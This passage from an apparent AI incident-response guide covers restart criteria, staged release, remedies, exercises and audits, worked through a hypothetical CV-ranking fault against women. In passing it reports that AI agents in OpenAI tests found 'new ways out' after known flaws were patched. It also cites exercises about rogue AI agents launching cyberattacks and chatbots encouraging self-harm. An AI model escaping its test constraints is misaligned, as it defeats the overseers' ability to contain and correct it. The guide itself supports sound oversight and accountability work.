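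Providers can settle many cases in advance by describing planned changes, and their limits, in the initial assessment. The Act expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn in use. The Irish company could plan to retrain every three months on the same kinds of data, provided the gap between men and women stays below one point. "Improvements as needed" would be too vague to count as a plan.

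Small updates can also add up. Six updates that each put women half a point further behind would produce a three-point gap, although none would look serious alone. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial modification. Providers that keep a fixed reference from their original tests can already run such a check.

*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among the Commission's planned guidance. The AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026. Whatever the final guidelines contain, the provider should record why it did or did not classify each repair as a substantial modification. If a repair requires a new assessment, the *Blue Guide* allows the provider to reuse tests and documents for the unaffected parts.

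### Criteria for restarting

Neither the Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a pass mark for restarting, so the company should write its own before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, a team under pressure from customers may decide that whatever it measured is good enough. For the repaired CV ranking, the criteria could be:

1. Engineers can make the fault appear and disappear by adding and removing its cause.
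2. The measured gap between men and women is below one percentage point, in a large enough test.
3. Results for other groups, and overall accuracy, are no worse than in the January version.
4. No applicant receives another person's score in 3,000 representative trials.
5. The alert for unequal results works on the new version, and engineers have tested the switch back to January.
6. The legal lead confirms that any new conformity assessment is complete and that no authority's order prevents the restart.
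7. A senior manager and someone outside the product team approve it.

The second criterion needs a sample size. To measure the gap to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, with about 20% of each sex shortlisted, the calculation is:

n = 1.96² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.01² ≈ 12,300 applications from each sex

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, the two products measure how much each group's rate varies by chance, and 0.01 is the margin of one percentage point. Halving the margin would quadruple the required sample to about 49,000.

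With 12,300 applications from each sex, a version that treats men and women alike would fail the test about once in 20 attempts, and a version with a true three-point gap would pass less than once in 10,000. The test is less likely to detect smaller gaps. A measured gap of 0.8 points could reflect a true gap of up to 1.8, so passing does not prove that the true gap is below one point. The company would need about 34,000 applications from each sex to show that the gap is below one point and still give a fair version an 80% chance of passing.

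The company already has most of this data, since 12,300 applications from each sex are about nine days' worth, and it can replay preserved applications in hours. It should replay applications from weeks that the engineers did not study while looking for the cause, because a repair may be fitted too closely to the applications they did study.

Rare failures require a different calculation. If a failure occurred in 0.1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Seeing no failures in 3,000 trials therefore puts the rate below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

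Even an error rate of 0.1% may be too high. At 20,000 applications a week, 20 people would receive somebody else's score, and it would take 60,000 trials without an error to show that the figure is below one a week. The trials must also resemble real use. Running 3,000 slightly edited copies of the same CV would test little of the variety in the CVs that applicants send.

The first criterion matters because tests cover only the failures someone anticipated. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI blocked only the flaws it knew about and restarted its tests, and the agents soon found new ways out. If engineers cannot find the cause, a good test score is a weak reason to restart the faulty version when an older one works.

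### Releasing the repair in stages

A replay cannot show how recruiters will react to a new ranking or whether the repaired version will work with every employer's software. The company should therefore release that version to a few employers first and wait at least a week before extending it to each larger group.

| Stage | Applications from each sex | Typical movement of the gap by chance | What it can reveal |
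|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 12,300 in total | 0.5 points | Unequal results, with no applicant at risk |
| 4 employers | 1,000 a week | 1.8 points | Crashes, odd shortlists, confused recruiters |
| 20 employers | 5,000 a week | 0.8 points | A three-point gap within about a week |
| 40 employers | 10,000 a week | 0.57 points | Smaller gaps, problems with unusual settings |

The stage with four employers limits the damage if the repair fails. With a three-point gap, about 30 women a week would lose a place instead of 300. But the company would need about four weeks to recognise such a gap from those employers alone, so it should do the large replay first. The four employers should include at least one from each country and cover different kinds of jobs.

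The Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr points out that trying an updated version on some users of an existing service might count as using the modified system. If the repair is a substantial modification, the company should finish the new conformity assessment before the first four employers receive the repaired system.

### Remedy for the people already harmed

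Repairing the software does not help the women it has already rejected. The employers have a list of everyone the January version would have shortlisted, and what they can offer depends on the status of each vacancy.

If the job is still open, the employer can add the person to the shortlist and have a recruiter read the application without seeing the faulty score. If somebody else already has the job, the employer can offer the person a place on the shortlist for the next similar vacancy. People the February version shortlisted by mistake should keep their places, since they did nothing wrong.

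Most of those affected would not have been hired anyway, but they lost the chance to be considered. If employers hire one in 20 of the people they shortlist, about 15 women a week missed out on a job because fewer women were shortlisted, and nobody can tell which 15. Paying lost salary to everyone on the list would therefore make little sense, but a second chance would be of some value to all of them.

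Some of the people affected will still be entitled to compensation. The AI Act gives them no right to it, but Directive 2006/54/EC requires Member States to provide real and effective compensation for sex discrimination. National rules differ; in Germany, for example, an applicant who would not have been hired even without the discrimination can claim at most three months' salary for the discrimination itself. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, would help a patient injured by a faulty triage system, but they don't cover discrimination or a lost job opportunity.

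Applicants will usually claim against the employer, even though the provider released the update. The contract should therefore specify how the two share the cost, and neither should delay offering to reconsider applicants while they argue about it.

The company should also remove the February scores from employers' live records and keep them only in the sealed incident file. Many employers keep rejected applicants' details for later vacancies, so a low score could count against a woman again months after the repair. The incident lead should keep the file open until each employer has reported how many people it contacted, reconsidered, interviewed and hired.

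### Adding the incident to the permanent tests

Every later version should have to pass a test for the February fault. The company can build the test from a comparison of shortlisting rates for men and women, and from pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break. Engineers should first confirm that the preserved February version fails the test, because if it passes, the test doesn't detect the fault.

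Keeping 24,600 real CVs permanently would be hard to justify under the GDPR, so the company should replace them with invented CVs that produce the same failure. It should keep these out of the training data, because a model trained on the test cases may pass without treating real applicants fairly. Whoever controls the fixed reference should also control this test set, keeping the old cases and adding new ones as jobs and CVs change.

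The company should run the same test on its other products and on any supplier's model it is considering. If the gap returns after the repair, staff should reopen the original investigation, because the corrective action has failed. It is safer to report the recurrence as a new serious incident with its own awareness date.

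## Rehearsing the plan and judging whether it works

The repaired ranking is back in use, and every later version has to pass a test for the February fault. The next incident will probably have a different cause, and it may happen on a weekend when the incident lead can't be reached. The company can run an exercise to find out how its staff would cope, although neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 expressly requires one.

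### Four kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, a small group talks through a realistic scenario under time pressure. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes this form as much lighter than technical exercises on simulated networks, and also relevant to less technical staff. But participants can agree to go back to the January version of a system without discovering that it no longer starts, so the company needs other exercises to test whether the rollback works.

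| Exercise | What staff do | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | Talk through a scenario as new facts arrive | Unclear roles, missing thresholds, disputes about who decides | Tools, passwords and alarms |
| Live rollback | Run copied applications through an older version on a separate server | Whether the old version works and how long the switch takes | Whether anyone would order the switch |
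| Unannounced alert | Respond to a fault that a colleague has planted in a copy of the data | Whether the alarm sounds and the person on call answers | The report, the investigation and the repair |
| Joint exercise with a supplier | Ask the supplier for logs and an earlier model version | Whether the contacts and contract terms work | How the supplier behaves when it denies the fault |

Engineers should rehearse the rollback after every major release, because changes such as a new database format can stop the older version from reading applications. Two tabletop exercises a year are probably enough for a small company. During an unannounced drill, one manager should know that the incident is invented and step in before anybody emails an authority or 40 employers about it.

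*AgentBnB* (2025), which proposes a browser-based exercise supported by a language model, lists common weaknesses of tabletop exercises. They take a lot of organising and follow predictable scripts, and participants often play several roles at once. Many leave out how legal, executive and operational teams depend on one another, and organisers seldom turn the lessons into lasting changes.

### A 90-minute exercise for the CV-ranking company

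Staff remember how the March incident ended, so this script starts like that incident but makes the measure that worked unavailable. Deputies play the incident lead, technical lead and legal lead, and the managers for product and customer support play themselves. A facilitator from outside the product team reads out new facts, while an observer notes who decided what and when. Participants may use only the real plan and contact list.

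| Minute | Time in the scenario | New information | To pass, the team must |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 10:00 | Last week the system shortlisted 20% of men and 17% of women. The incident lead is on a flight. | Reach the deputy within five minutes, find out whether the gap affects one employer or many, and set level 2 |
| 15 | 11:00 | The gap appears at all 40 employers. A scheduled job will delete old logs at noon. | Pause the deletion before discussing the cause, and ask employers to stop using the rankings |
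| 30 | 13:00 | In a test on 2,000 applications from women, the previous version shortlists only 340, as few as the current one. | Recognise that going back won't help, save a copy of the system, and pause the ranking |
| 45 | 14:00 | Support staff find an email from an employer in Cork, sent last Thursday, about a shortlist with very few women. | Record both possible awareness dates and start the reports for Ireland, Germany and Spain |
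| 60 | 15:30 | The largest customer refuses to read CVs by hand and threatens to cancel. | Keep the ranking off, and explain the manual fallback and the employer's own duty to suspend |
| 70 | 16:30 | A journalist asks how many women missed out on a job. | Have one named person answer, using the figures in the report and without guessing |
| 75 to 90 | Debrief | None | Give every weakness an owner and a date |

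The email from Cork puts pressure on the legal lead because the two-day limit for a widespread infringement would expire that night under the stricter reading of "awareness".

The team fails the exercise if it loses evidence, leaves the ranking running past minute 45 or has no draft report by minute 75. Any other missed criterion becomes a corrective action. The company should tell participants beforehand that it is testing the plan and won't use the results in anyone's appraisal. Otherwise they may hide their confusion, and that confusion is the most useful thing the observer could record.

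### What documented exercises found

*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published model for a rehearsal, a 90-minute exercise at the US National Defense University in September 2023. Participants took seven roles on an intelligence agency's incident team, from data scientist to deputy director. They received a report that the agency's tool for detecting fake videos was unreliable, then faced a series of complications. The scenario drew on tests of real deepfake detectors. One detector was six times more likely to mistake a genuine video for a fake when it showed an East Asian face than when it showed a white one.

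The student who played the senior analyst tried to gain time for human checks, but also to have the failure blamed on the tool rather than the analysts. This led to conflict with the data scientist. Under pressure from an imminent invasion in the scenario, the group went ahead with its assessment of the video and was wrong. The student thought the group had decided slowly because its members barely knew one another. This is one student's account of a single session, but it supports holding exercises with the people who would have to work together in a real incident.

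Government exercises have mostly concerned attacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional state-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. A severity scale addresses the first problem, and contract terms on logs help with the second.

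*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. A company can respond more easily if it has already chosen containment measures that work whatever the cause.

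The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first AI exercise with industry in June 2024, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts. A second exercise tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. According to CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the final version includes checklists of what to share. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the aims of both exercises but no detailed results. In *Thoughts*, Lucas praised the first exercise but found "information sharing" too broad a problem, because each organisation is missing different information and has different reasons to share what it has. A joint exercise with a supplier should therefore test something narrow, such as whether the supplier can restore last month's model within four hours.

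CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) found that organisations in a large cyber exercise still had trouble linking their technical and business responses. AI teams are likely to have the same problem. In the CV-ranking case, this would mean engineers pausing the ranking while account managers were still promising customers that it worked.

The emphasis on attackers is a poor guide to what most companies should rehearse. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. That share may have changed, since attackers now have far better tools, but a company that rehearses only attacks will have no practice handling faults it caused itself.

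### Measures and how they mislead

The incident log records how staff performed in a real incident, which exercises can only help predict. The table applies six common measures to the March incident, assuming that the faulty version went live on Monday 28 February and that the company reported at midday on Tuesday 7 March.

| Measure | March incident | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect: from the start of the fault to the first alert | About 7 days | Faults that nobody finds don't count |
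| Time to contain: from the alert to the end of the harm | 3.5 hours | Staff may disagree about when the harm ended |
| Time to report: from awareness to the report | 26 hours | A company that recognises incidents late can still look fast |
| Share first found by outsiders | None of 1 | It falls if complaining becomes harder |
| Repeat incidents with the same cause | None | It depends on how broadly staff define a cause |
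| Corrective actions past their due date | None yet | Staff can move the date or close an action without checking it |

Time to detect matters most here. About 300 women lost a place before the alert and about six between the alert and the switch, so a company that measured only its speed after an alert would miss 98% of the harm. Average detection time can also mislead. If a company finds nine faults in a day each and then a tenth after 200 days, its average rises to 21 days, even though finding the old fault was an improvement. The company should report the median, which is still one day, and list the slowest cases separately.

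"Contained" could mean 11:15, when the company asked employers to stop using the rankings, or 13:30, when it switched versions. Sidhu and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the European Commission's report form, where an incident's "end date" could be the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. The company should choose one definition and keep to it. It should also separate the severity levels, because minor problems may stay open for weeks without harming anyone.

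The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the dates of the incident, its detection, the provider's "awareness date of reportability" and the report. A company that copies these fields into its log can calculate most of its response times automatically. A provider may realise that an incident is reportable days after learning of it, so the log should also record the date of the first warning. Otherwise, the figures will not show delays caused by a slow legal assessment.

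The share of incidents that outsiders find first can improve even when they find as many as before. Suppose customers found six of last year's 12 incidents. This year they again find six, but a new monitor finds 12 additional small faults, so the customers' share falls from 50% to 25%. The company should therefore publish the number beside the percentage. The count of repeat incidents depends on how broadly causes are defined, since almost every incident repeats if the cause is "human error" and none will if it is "wrong career-gap penalty in the February version". For overdue actions, the log should keep the original due date and show which actions leave people at risk.

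### Separating wider use from greater harm

An incident count, like a complaint count, can rise because more people use the system or because staff get better at noticing faults. A small rise, such as from four to six a year, could also be due to chance.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to distinguish wider use of a system from greater harm per use. Analysts estimate the system's use and the harm it does in two periods, then compare the trends. The trend is "escalating" if use and harm per use both rise, "mitigating" if use rises while harm per use falls, "concentrating" (on fewer people) if use falls while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. When the data are too weak, the analyst leaves the case unclassified.

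The main example concerns people in the United States who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These conversations rose from an estimated 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by about two-thirds, even though their share fell from 60% to 33%.

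The figures are rough because the researchers extended OpenAI's published data to every chatbot. Their model gives a 59% probability that the trend is "mitigating", a 10% probability that it is "escalating" and a 32% probability that nobody can tell. The label "mitigating" can also sound too comforting. Regulators need the harm per conversation to compare two versions of a chatbot, but a health service planning for patients needs to know the total harm.

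The method addresses a real demand. The researchers interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and surveyed 44, many of them the same people. In the survey, 80% said they would apply the method, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the work was sound. But people in this field were likely to welcome such a tool anyway, and saying they would use it is easier than collecting the data.

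The framework does not show whether one company's incident count rose because detection improved or because harm increased. To check, the company can run its current monitor over last year's preserved data. If the current monitor finds ten incidents where the old one found four, better detection may explain most of this year's rise.

### What an auditor checks

An internal auditor can start with the written plan. Brennen lists nine topics that an incident response policy should address:

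1. who takes part in the response;
2. who makes decisions during an incident;
3. how to triage incidents;
4. how to reproduce and verify them;
5. when to watch a problem and when to intervene;
6. how to keep custody of affected systems and data;
7. how to communicate during and after an incident;
8. who is accountable for the response;
9. who revises the policy.

A plan can cover all nine and still fail, so the auditor also needs to follow real cases. The auditor can pick an alert and trace it through the decision, the containment, any report and the corrective action, or start with a customer's complaint and check whether it reached the incident log. The auditor should also compare some recent updates with their release tests, ring the on-call number in the evening, and ask an engineer to demonstrate the rollback.

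A small random sample can miss a serious weakness. If six of 60 incident files lack a reasoned decision on reporting, a sample of ten files has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. The auditor should read every file at levels 1 and 2 and every decision not to report, and sample only the rest. An outside certifier looks for similar evidence, including the company's own audits and management reviews, but usually has only a few days on site each year.

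An inspection at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found gaps that would hinder its response to AI incidents. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools that staff used to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. Inspectors from the department's independent watchdog interviewed officials and reviewed 135 instructions that staff had shared for the tools, 79 of them clinical. They found no reporting route specific to AI and no way to identify afterwards which records staff had written with the tools, so the department could not readily detect patterns or investigate safety events.

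The department had also classed a dedicated AI note-taking tool as high-impact, which made it subject to testing and oversight requirements, but had not done the same for the chat tools staff used for similar work. The inspectors made three recommendations, on oversight, safeguards and monitoring. The department agreed with two and accepted the third in principle. It had already begun to adapt its patient safety reporting system after the inspectors' early warning in January.

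The Irish company's auditor could borrow the traceability test by choosing one rejected applicant and asking staff for the system version, the score and the recruiter's action. If staff need two days to find these records, they will struggle to find them for 8,300 women.

Several signs suggest that a plan exists only on paper:

- The contact list includes people who have left the company.
- The plan names a model version that nobody uses any more.
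- Staff wrote the criteria for restarting after they saw the test results.
- Every corrective action closed in the week before the audit.
- No exercise has ever led to a change.
- The log contains no alerts or near misses.

If the alarm log is empty after a year, the alarm is probably broken or people are ignoring it. The company expects about four false alarms a year from its one-point threshold, so a working alarm has less than a 2% chance of staying silent for a whole year.

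### Evidence on how companies respond

In the largest recent study of incident records, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) analysed 480 cases from the AI Incident Database from 2020 to 2026. They used software to search the reports for words and other signs that companies had monitored their systems, reported the incident or taken other steps that the AI Act, the GDPR or NIST's risk framework calls for. The software found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act in 77.1% of cases. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 456 of the incidents, while the organisations discovered only 24 through their own monitoring.

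Among those 24 incidents, 87.5% at least partly met the study's test for monitoring, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the 24 may come from unusually well-run organisations. A bigger problem is that the software counted how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so the coding itself produced part of the difference. "Non-compliance" is also the wrong word for most of these cases, because Article 72 does not yet bind any provider.

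The study also reports that 92.7% of the incidents lacked a response plan. News stories about harmful chatbots rarely mention their makers' internal procedures, so this figure mostly reflects what the news covered. Results also depend on method. Mumtaz and colleagues found a recall, suspension or shutdown in 57.5% of incidents, while Perez used language models to code another collection and reported that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of cases. The exact percentages are not a sound basis for policy until experts check such automated coding by hand.

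Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for incident response and investigation. OpenAI and Cohere mentioned a response plan without giving operational details. The researchers stress that public documents do not reflect everything a company does internally. A detailed document also does not prove that the company follows it.

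The best operational data come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which uses Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Monitors for generative AI also had a higher false-alarm rate (11.0% against 3.8%), and staff took about 70% longer on average to bring incidents under control. Almost half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of these differences. Most of the incidents involved slow or failed services, and only 14.5% of the serious ones involved invalid output, so the figures are a weak guide to cases of discrimination.

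### What public records cannot show

Mengesha and colleagues explain that before an incident enters a public database, somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer often passes all these stages, but slow harm spread over many people seldom does. The February fall would probably have failed at the detection stage, since no rejected woman could have noticed it.

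The databases also depend on a few sources. Just 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically but may split one event into several if the articles appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

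Public records of AI incidents cannot show how common incidents are, how many a company caught before anyone outside noticed, or whether the company had a response plan. They are still useful for designing response exercises because they describe real failures.

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI incident response plan reduces harm. Mumtaz and colleagues say they could not run a controlled experiment. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that staff resolved incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide. But companies tend to write guides for familiar problems, which are easier to solve anyway, and a faster repair does not always mean less harm.

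A large company could run a better test itself. It could train a random half of its product teams first, plant the same faults in copies of every team's data, and compare how long the trained and untrained teams took to find and contain them. The company would measure speed directly, but would have to calculate the harm avoided from the time saved. For a fault like the one in February, the calculation is simple, because each day saved would keep about 40 more women on a shortlist.
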